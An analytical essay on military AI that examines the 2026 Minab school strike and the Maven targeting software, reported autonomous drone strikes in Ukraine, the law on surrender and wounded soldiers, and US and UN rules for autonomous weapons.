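CNN's sources describe different warnings, which did arrive. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that databases flagged intelligence on possible targets in Iran as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The Pentagon had built these alerts into the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school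 strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts concerned the age of the information, so an officer could have known that the file on the Minab site was old without knowing that the site was now a school.

If CNN's sources are right, the alert was a reason to get a new satellite photograph. That would weaken the argument in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare new photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

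### What Maven is reported to have done

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, included the school among its recommended targets on the first day of the war because military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports this account and adds that some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes.

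In March, however, officials told The New York Times (2026) that they thought the error was an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was giving his own view and not the findings of the review.

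These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have processed the record correctly and recommended the target it described, and a person could then have approved the strike. In that case, the software would have worked as designed and Petraeus would be right, but the recommendation would still have helped to put a school on the list. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is too strong, because the findings he summarises also include old intelligence and staff cuts.

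The most important disagreement is over who was responsible for noticing that the record was old. Bloomberg's sources said some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir says that was never its responsibility. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to make.

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut about 90 per cent of the staff who work on reducing civilian harm, according to Bloomberg's investigation. CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. A specialist might have missed the mistake, but comparing a target file with a recent photograph is the kind of work such a team could do.

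The Pentagon has also been slow to examine the strike. The first two stages of its standard damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to US responsibility. The third, in which DIA analysts usually study all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, while another source said both could have run at once. The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, but by 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, so officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

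### When is a mistake of fact reasonable?

Attackers can misidentify a target and still have met their duty to verify it, because the legal test is based on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, destroying towns in northern Norway. The Soviet advance he feared never came, but the judges held that he could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared to him that the destruction was necessary.

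An officer at CENTCOM might make a similar argument. The record described a Revolutionary Guard site next to a real naval base, and the officer had hundreds of other targets to prepare. Under the Pentagon's own manual, people and objects are presumed protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise, and the main database identified this site as military.

The reported alert is the first of two objections to this argument. Relying on a file that appears current is an honest mistake, and perhaps a reasonable one. But an officer who has read that the file is years old knows it may no longer be accurate, and going ahead without checking again is closer to a gamble than to a mistake.

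The other is how much checking was feasible. Soldiers under fire may have to act on very little information, but the school was a fixed building, and the United States chose the day the war began. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target file with a recent satellite image and a public map. Checking the 1,000 or so targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours would take about 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for 63 analysts. The half-hour is an invented figure, but the true figure would have to be much higher to make the check unfeasible for a military as large as that of the United States. If planners received the order for a very large assault only days before it began, that may excuse them, but it is a weak defence for the government that set the date.

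The UN mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, as Lotz reports. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The strike could be indiscriminate even though the missile was precise and hit the building it was aimed at, because an attack has to be directed at a specific military objective, and an attacker who has not established what a building is arguably has no such objective. Deliberately attacking civilians is a separate crime, and an attacker who sincerely believed that the building was a naval facility would normally not be guilty of it. Amnesty International (2026) argued in March that failures of precaution could make this a case of "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack".

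The mission's findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. A criminal court would need to know what each person who approved the strike had seen beforehand. The United States' responsibility as a state depends less on what individuals saw, because it had the 2019 note even if no commander had read it.

A planner who knew about the school might still have been allowed to attack the base beside it. But the planner would have had to include the children in the proportionality assessment and, under the duty of precaution, consider the obvious alternative of striking when the school was empty.

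### A sound definition and an old record

CENTCOM staff mistakenly treated the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which it had been some ten years earlier. Such a facility is usually a military objective, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone at CENTCOM misunderstood the term.

A target database records whether a site was a military objective when someone last actually checked it. The law requires the site to be a military objective at the time of the strike. Even software that reads the database perfectly gets only the site's status on the date of that last check.

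Even slow change can produce many errors in a long list of targets. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the sites in a database stop being military objectives. If an army attacks 1,000 sites that it last checked a year ago, about 10 of them will no longer be lawful targets. If it last checked them ten years ago, the number rises to about 96, even with the same definition and software. The real rate of change in Iran is unknown, and many of the former military sites would be empty rather than used as schools.

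Correcting the record once isn't enough either. Satellite images in the Newswav report show that a clinic near the school was also walled off at some point between 2022 and 2024. Even if the analyst's 2019 note about the school had reached the main database, the record would have been wrong about the clinic a few years later.

Somebody therefore has to check the target again shortly before the strike. An autonomous weapon or a drone crew can do part of that check when the target comes into view. A Tomahawk sent to a fixed position doesn't allow this, so the last check has to happen before launch. NATO's procedures require positive identification before an engagement, but people can correctly identify a building as the one in the file when the file is wrong about what the building is used for.

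Giving every record an expiry date could enforce a late check. A site would drop off the list unless an analyst had confirmed its use within, say, the past 30 days. With the alerts that CNN describes, an old target instead stayed on the list unless a commander acted on the warning. People in a rush tend to leave things as they are, and an expiry date would make that safer. It would also remove some genuine targets, so a commander might reasonably want the power to restore one in an emergency, with a name and a reason attached.

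### More AI as a remedy

Much of the response so far has been to use more AI. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers have missed, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Some CENTCOM staff had reportedly thought Maven already made these checks. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has announced an initiative on AI agents, and that some targeting experts want software to compare target files with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. At the end of August, the Pentagon was also exploring whether to partly restore its civilian protection programme, according to an NPR report that Lotz links to.

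The case for automatic checks is strong when the evidence is as plain as it was in Minab. Software can compare old and new images of every site on a list, including sites whose files no analyst has opened for years. It could also have connected the 2019 note to the target file, if it had access to both systems.

How much the software would help depends on its errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and that the software flags 18 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 980. At half an hour per flag, analysts would need 58 hours to examine all 116, instead of 500 hours to check every site. But fewer than one flag in six would be correct, so a commander in a hurry may start to dismiss the flags, and two civilian sites would remain on the list unflagged. The staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence would probably have assumed that an unflagged site had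 been cleared.

Maven's past performance gives some reason for caution. It identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon figures that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 report. Those figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. They also measure a different task, and noticing that a wall and a playground have appeared is easier than recognising a camouflaged vehicle. An enemy who knew that the check relied on public maps could also label a barracks as a school.

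The more serious objection to better detection is that the Minab strike may have gone ahead despite a warning. If CNN's sources are right, the software had already alerted commanders that the intelligence was old, and they proceeded anyway. Better detection would give commanders a more specific alert, such as "this site appears to be a school", which is harder to dismiss than a notice that a file is old. Someone would still need the time to investigate the alert and the authority to hold the strike until they had finished.

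## Should a weapon ever be allowed to select people as its targets?

The missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to positions people had chosen. In two incidents in Ukraine, drones reportedly selected their targets after launch, with nobody watching. In one, near Bakhmut, the drones reportedly killed soldiers. In the other, a drone searching for fuel tanks killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

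### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a trial held about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, on the eastern front. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a stretch of the front line that their users had picked in advance, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched for targets and attacked them. Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* quotes him as saying that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead", and that the drones sent back no video. Later flights by piloted drones suggested that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

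Very little else about the selection of targets is public. Kokhanovskyy did not explain what data the software was trained on, or whether it could tell a soldier from anyone else, or a man firing from a man with his hands up. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If he meant this literally, the target profile was any person or vehicle in the area, and only the choice of area protected anyone. But he was speaking at a press event and may have been exaggerating.

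He was also not at the test, which he said a military unit ran. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, a Hungarian account of the interview, adds that his present company took no part. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukrainian policy forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack. The deaths were inferred from the later drones' images, and many other things could have killed two soldiers on that stretch of front.

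### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approaches, onboard software picks the exact target from the types of object it has learned to recognise, in this case propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

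The evidence here is better than for Bakhmut, though it comes from one side in the war. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. Ukrainian experts said they had read the code on one of the computers, and that it showed what kinds of target the drone was meant to recognise. Reporters photographed the computers from two drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

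In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That fairly describes the software, but the operators had also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find people. The rules on proportionality and precaution already apply to that choice, which is no harder to trace to a person than the choice to shell the same petrol station.

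A ban on weapons that select people would not have covered the drone, because it was not searching for people. The Red Cross proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would have covered it, because a petrol station is not such an object. Russia might have ignored either rule. Meduza reports that a former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine had also tested systems in Crimea that select their own targets. This makes Kokhanovskyy's story more plausible but does not confirm it.

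### Why the Red Cross wants a ban

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to attack people directly. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December post on its law and policy blog, repeats the call.

Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can depend on more than his visible actions. A civilian carrying rifles out of an army base keeps his protection from attack if he has stolen them to sell, but loses it if he is taking them to the enemy. A camera would show the same man with the same rifles in both cases. Only his purpose and the rifles' destination differ.

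A person's protection can also change within seconds. A soldier who was firing a moment ago may now be unconscious, waving his arms incoherently in terrible pain, or moving towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment. That last movement can look like an attack. The difference usually lies in the context, such as what happened just before and whether he has dropped his rifle.

An autonomous weapon checks these people against a profile that its designers wrote or trained beforehand. The ICRC argues that such a profile is unlikely to account for all the signs that someone is protected, because there is no complete list of them. The person who activates the weapon cannot make up for this, since they don't know who will trigger it or what that person will be doing. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose "a significant risk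 of IHL violations".

This claim about risk is more convincing against a weapon that relies on a written list of signs than against one that uses machine learning. A model trained on thousands of videos can respond to combinations of signs that nobody thought to list. But somebody would have to collect the videos, and actors in a training exercise may not reproduce how people behave when they are surrendering or badly hurt. A commander would also find it hard to learn which signs the model had missed.

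The ICRC also argues that scale matters. IHL forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A single missile that kills a man just as he decides to surrender doesn't breach this rule. Using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury might, depending on how an army uses them, because later strikes would hit people whom earlier strikes had put out of the fight.

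Suppose ten soldiers hold a trench, and ten drones arrive one minute apart, each looking for a human shape. The first three explosions kill three soldiers and leave four unable to move, and the remaining three raise their hands in surrender. Everyone still alive in the trench is now legally protected from attack, but seven more drones are on their way. An army that sent the drones knowing this could hardly claim to have allowed for survivors.

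### Recognising surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) that it could be ethical to use an autonomous weapon that can't reliably recognise surrender, if the enemy had only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. Similarly, few people would blame gunners for hitting an enemy who raised a white flag two seconds before the shell landed. Sparrow expected the use of weapons with a high degree of autonomy, or a long time between release and impact, to remain controversial until they could recognise surrender.

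The longer a weapon is in the air, the more likely its target is to surrender before it strikes. If a soldier under attack has a 1 per cent chance of surrendering in any given minute, the chance that he surrenders during a shell's 30-second flight is about half of 1 per cent. The chance that he surrenders while a drone circles for two hours is 70 per cent. The gunner's decision that he is a valid target is almost always still correct when a shell lands, but it probably no longer is after two hours, so the drone has to be able to detect a surrender.

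Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics demand more of machines in recognizing surrender than the law demands of anyone. Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the soldier has to make his intention clear and the enemy doesn't have to guess it. The accepted signs are fairly simple physical acts, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands, and a machine doesn't need to understand intentions to detect raised hands. These acts usually also leave the person less able to fight.

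This reading of the treaty seems right, and it answers critics who say a machine would have to read minds. Wood also says machines can already recognise such signs reliably, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It consists of two 2015 accounts of South Korean sentry guns that can reportedly order people to surrender and detect several signs that they have done so. A gun that watches a fixed strip of ground has an easier task than a quadcopter flying through smoke over broken trenches.

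Even a good detector may fail to protect a surrendering soldier who encounters many drones. Suppose each drone recognises his surrender nine times out of ten. If ten drones find him and their errors are independent, he has a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Drones that run the same software would tend to make the same errors, which would be better for most soldiers and worse for a few. Every drone might fail to recognise the surrender of a man with a broken arm who can raise only one hand. Ten human soldiers would be less likely to all make that mistake.

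An enemy could also exploit a reliable surrender detector. If drones spared anyone with raised hands, troops could cross open ground with their hands up and pick up rifles on the other side. Faking surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which violates IHL, but an army that lost positions this way would be tempted to set its drones to require stronger evidence of surrender. The drones would then kill some people who really were surrendering. A soldier who suspects a trick can keep a gun on the person and order them to lie down, whereas a drone that is itself a flying bomb can only attack, wait or leave.

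Someone also has to accept the surrender. The operator of a piloted drone can see a man drop his rifle and guide him towards captivity. According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones near Bakhmut had no connection to anyone, so even if one had spared a surrendering soldier, its users could not have learned from it that he was there.

### What should a machine notice about the wounded?

Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise because they may not be able to signal anything. The protocol protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and Wood argues that this depends on what the attacker is able to know. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each man before they fire, but the crew of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench can't, and the law doesn't require them to. This applies the principle from the Rendulic case to the wounded. The legal standard for an autonomous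 weapon would similarly depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

Taken alone, this reasoning would reward armies for buying worse sensors. A drone with a cheap camera could not recognise the wounded, so nobody could say that it should have. The rules on precaution would do little to prevent this, because they require attackers to choose weapons that minimise incidental harm to civilians, but not harm to enemy soldiers.

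Wood acknowledges the danger in a footnote and sets a limit. An autonomous weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would amount to denial of quarter. So all autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or their users must deploy them so that the problem cannot arise, for example in single strikes that cannot kill anyone wounded by an earlier one. This limit is important enough to belong in the main argument. It brings Wood close to Sparrow and would rule out sending the ten drones into the trench one after another.

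A related disagreement concerns people who are helpless but unhurt. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that a defenceless enemy is out of the fight even if he has not laid down his arms. Wood rejects this because an unarmed soldier can still kill, and anyone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to go on fighting. A soldier who has no ammunition left and is running across a field with a quadcopter behind him may already be protected under the commentary's view. Wood's view would require him to stop and surrender to the quadcopter, which helps him only if it can recognise that he is surrendering.

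### A rule about weapons or a rule about uses?

Wood argues more broadly that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. Some anti-tank weapons find vehicles by their sound or by vibrations in the ground, and may mistake a bulldozer for a tank. That doesn't make the weapons themselves unlawful, but using them at a building site may be. The law does ban weapons that nobody could direct at a military target in any setting. Wood argues that this ban doesn't cover existing and near-future autonomous weapons, because there are places where they would hit only lawful targets.

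The same reasoning applies to weapons that attack people. In a war between uniformed armies, the weapon has to recognize enemy uniforms about as well as a soldier could in the same position, and Wood thinks machines can already do this. If a weapon is worse at this, a commander may still be able to use it where civilians are unlikely to be.

This is a strong reply to the claim that current law already forbids all such weapons. It is weaker against the ICRC, which describes a serious risk of violations and asks states to adopt a new rule. People can agree that a weapon has some lawful uses and still want to ban it, as most states did with anti-personnel mines. The argument from uniforms also doesn't apply to wars like the one in the rebel-held valley, where the guard and the villager both wear ordinary clothes.

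### Compared with which soldiers?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, defends autonomous weapons on different grounds in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in dangerous and uncertain situations. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than human soldiers ever have.

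Surrender supports his argument. Soldiers who have just lost friends sometimes shoot men who have their hands up. Others shoot because they fear the man is hiding a grenade, and an officer can't reasonably order a frightened private to walk up and check. A drone doesn't act out of revenge or fear, and an army can accept losing it, so its designers could make it wait in situations where a soldier would fire to protect himself.

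The alternative to an autonomous drone may also be less discriminating than a careful infantryman. If jamming cuts the link to a piloted drone and commanders use artillery on the trench instead, the shells will kill everyone near where they land, including anyone surrendering. An autonomous drone that could recognise even half of the people surrendering would save lives by comparison.

These are good reasons to want such a weapon if somebody can build it, but they don't justify using one that attacks whatever it finds. Testing Heller's prediction about how often machines and soldiers would break the law requires records of what each did. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Nobody can say whether the soldiers hit near Bakhmut were shooting, sleeping or trying to surrender. Soldiers' conduct is poorly documented too, since those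 who shoot prisoners rarely report it.

An army could gather some of the evidence without killing anyone. It could fly unarmed camera drones over exercises in which volunteers act out surrendering, being wounded or continuing to fight. Soldiers would judge the same scenes under time pressure, and the drones would have to do better than the soldiers on gestures and injuries that the drones' developers had not seen. The exercises would leave out real terror and pain, but a weapon that failed in them would be unlikely to succeed in battle.

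### Areas that hold only combatants

The case for letting a weapon select people as targets is easier to make if the weapon is confined to places where there are only enemy soldiers, such as a trench line with empty fields on both sides. The software can then attack any human shape and hardly needs to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The drones near Bakhmut apparently worked this way.

The argument for letting a weapon attack any human shape in a zone resembles the argument for a weapon that attacks enemy warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. But a warship's target profile describes the ship itself, whereas a profile that matches any human shape includes nothing that makes a person a legitimate target. The weapon is therefore using presence in the zone as a proxy for being a combatant.

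How well location works as a proxy for combatant status depends first on who is there. Front-line towns seldom empty completely, because some people are too old or ill to leave, or have nowhere to go. They remain civilians even if an army has ordered everyone out, and *Dragomir Milošević* is a precedent against judging an attack by the zone in which it takes place. Treating everyone in an area as a combatant also reverses the presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

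The proxy becomes less accurate as the attack goes on, even in an area with no civilians. Suppose a trench system holds 98 fighters and two medics. When the first drone arrives, 98 per cent of the people it can find are lawful targets. An hour later, 20 of the fighters are dead, 30 are too badly wounded to fight, ten are trying to surrender and 38 are still fighting. Of the 80 people still alive, 42 are now protected, counting the medics. A drone that attacks any living person it finds is now more likely than not to attack a protected person.

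Commanders could reduce the problem by keeping the area small, looking at it just before launch, and having all the drones strike almost at once. The attack would then be much like an artillery barrage. The ICRC's legal argument is weakest here, because the ICRC mainly contrasts autonomous weapons with those whose user applies force to a specific target at a specific time and place. A commander who sends ten drones into one trench for one minute comes close to doing that.

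What remains of the case for a complete ban is a doubt about whether armies would keep to such conditions. A commander who has used ten drones on one trench for a minute could use a thousand on 20 kilometres of front for a night, with the same software and no new purchase except more drones. States first tried restrictions and precautions for anti-personnel mines, the ICRC recalls, and turned to a ban later. On the other hand, mines stay in the ground for decades after a war, and a drone's battery runs out within hours, so the lesson from mines carries over only in part. (Whether states will agree on either a ban or conditions is a question of diplomacy.)

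### Being killed as a match

Some people would object to these weapons even if they never made a mistake. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic who spoke to New Scientist about the Bakhmut test called it a theft of human dignity. Article 36 argues that a system that kills people because sensor readings fit a profile treats them as objects. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, draws on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous weapons both encourage people to see their targets as worth less and weaken the moral agency of those who do the killing.

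Artillery is an obvious problem for the simplest version of this argument. If the indignity lies in being killed by something that cannot recognise a human being, shells have inflicted it on soldiers for centuries, and few people want to ban artillery for that reason. One could answer that a gunner decides on each attack knowing that people will probably die, and so takes responsibility for their deaths. This answer works better against a drone that patrols for two hours than against drones sent into a trench for one minute. The commander who sends drones into the trench takes responsibility as the gunner does, but nobody decides to attack the particular people the patrolling drone finds.

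A sniper's legal reason for shooting may be no more personal than the reason for a drone strike, even though he can see the face of the man he kills. A soldier who followed the US instruction card from Iraq and shot an unarmed enemy would also be matching a person to a category.

A sniper can decline to shoot. George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers no longer looked to him like a Fascist, only like another person. A weapon that selected people by uniform or position would have fired, and the shot would have been lawful.

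Heller could reply that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel, and that they have been both. This is true, and it is a reason not to base the dignity argument on how well people behave. The argument must rest on the claim that having someone who can see the person and hold back matters in itself. That claim is strongest against weapons that target individuals one at a time, as a sniper does, and weakest against a single short strike on a position.

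Renic and Schwarz's version of the argument also applies to some killing in which people formally make the decision. An officer who approves names from a list at 20 seconds each has little chance to see anything about each person beyond the software's match. Anyone who accepts their argument should worry about Lavender, as the intelligence officers described it, at least as much as about the drones near Bakhmut. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not cover such a system.

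Supporters of the dignity argument have to accept that if a weapon spared more surrendering soldiers than human troops do, banning it would mean that more of those soldiers died. A soldier might prefer to face the weapon if it gave him a better chance of living, whether or not it recognised him as a person. Nobody has yet publicly shown that such a weapon exists, but if Kokhanovskyy's account is true, cruder ones already put soldiers at risk.

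## Who sets the criteria: armed forces, treaties or AI companies?

When an army confines its drones to one trench for one minute, it may have set that limit itself, or the limit may come from a treaty or from the company that supplied the software. Some limits restrict the target, for example by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature. Others require a person to exercise judgement over the use of force, and leave that person to work out what the law allows the army to attack. Most of the limits that governments have written specifically for military AI are of this second kind.

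### What the US directive requires

The best-known national policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The central rule is that autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

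It imposes a procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. The officials check that the weapon can finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will stop or prompt an operator for input if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that testing has been realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If developers substantially change the software or the intended targets, they need a new approval. For example, if officials had approved an American Harpy only against radars, engineers could not add lorries to its target library without a new approval.

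Under the directive, the type of target matters mainly for exemptions from senior review. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision can skip the review because it defends the crew and attacks only military equipment. A gun that guards a base by firing at people who climb the fence would need the review, even with the same supervision. The distinction between people and equipment affects only who has to approve the weapon.

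Under the directive, weapons that attack only what an operator has selected count as "semi-autonomous" and are also exempt from the senior review. The operator must have selected either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a model of tank isn't enough. An army therefore can't call a weapon human-directed just because a person chose the category of target, as the Harpy's operators do when they load its library of radar signals.

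The testing is meant to make failures called "unintended engagements" rare, but the definition of the term is unclear when a commander is mistaken about a target. It covers the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose a commander believes that only the enemy uses a road and sends a weapon against every lorry on it, and the weapon destroys a lorry carrying a family. The commander meant to hit every lorry but not a family, so it is unclear whether the definition covers this strike. An engineer checking whether the weapon recognised lorries would probably record a success.

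### Where the definition of a target comes from

The directive requires anyone who uses the weapon to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, which determine what a valid target is. For American forces, the department interprets that law in its law of war manual, which takes a wider view of membership of an armed group than the Red Cross does. If the United States used an autonomous weapon in the rebel-held valley, the manual's view of membership would matter more to the villager than anything in Directive 3000.09.

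Several other standards similarly describe what people must do without describing a target. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the United Kingdom's requirement for "appropriate human oversight", NATO's requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a call by 42 states in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

Policies on autonomy have good reason to leave the list of lawful targets to others, since a policy has to cover every war a country might fight, while the list depends on the enemy and changes from week to week. But this division also allows a mistaken category of target to pass through a careful process, because reviewers can confirm that a weapon reliably finds the targets its users specify, years before anyone decides what those targets will be.

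Outsiders can't easily check how the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, so the public couldn't know whether the department had approved a weapon that selects people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The statutory text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, which at least makes it harder to use them unnoticed.

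### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and to operate within the law. It does not list permitted or forbidden targets.

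The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public standard.

Much of the debate about the update concerns software that recommends targets. The 2023 text excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out Maven. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by both autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an incident could cause the United States to lose access to bases in other countries.

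NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. That is a fair description for AI that only advises, but the directive does require rigorous tests of AI inside weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to fix this by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* more modestly proposes tightening the existing definitions, because people use the same terms for different things.

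The CSIS proposal would have a limited effect. If Maven counted as part of a weapon system, the Pentagon would have to test it against enemies who adapt, and the staff who use it would have to be able to audit its data sources. The audit requirement is relevant to Minab, where staff reportedly disagreed with the supplier about who was checking for old records. But because a person approves each strike, the combined system would probably count as semi-autonomous and so still be exempt from the senior review.

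### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on a draft, which the group's chair revised after each round of talks.

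The drafts of May and December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that the draft report of July 2026 did not contain this restriction. The July draft did prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and adequately predictable and reliable target identification.

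These requirements are useful, but a weapon could meet them and still select people as targets. A drone that very predictably attacks human shapes in a trench would meet the predictability requirement.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari welcomes the report as a breakthrough but argues that its definition leaves important questions open.

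The chair's text of 5 June had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari's example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be part of the weapon. The September report refers instead to components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this because "operating together" can describe a much looser arrangement.

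The change could matter for target-recommendation software. If an army connected a program like Maven to a group of drones that attacked whatever the program ranked highest, the program could be part of an autonomous weapon under the September wording. If an officer had to approve each strike, the definition would not cover the system, because it would no longer act without human intervention. Even a 20-second approval would probably be enough to take the system outside the treaty.

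### What the November conference decided

The experts' report went to a review conference of the CCW's parties in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans for what should come next. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

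Many states supported binding rules. In late October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up 77 per cent of its members, enough to win almost any vote but not enough for consensus.

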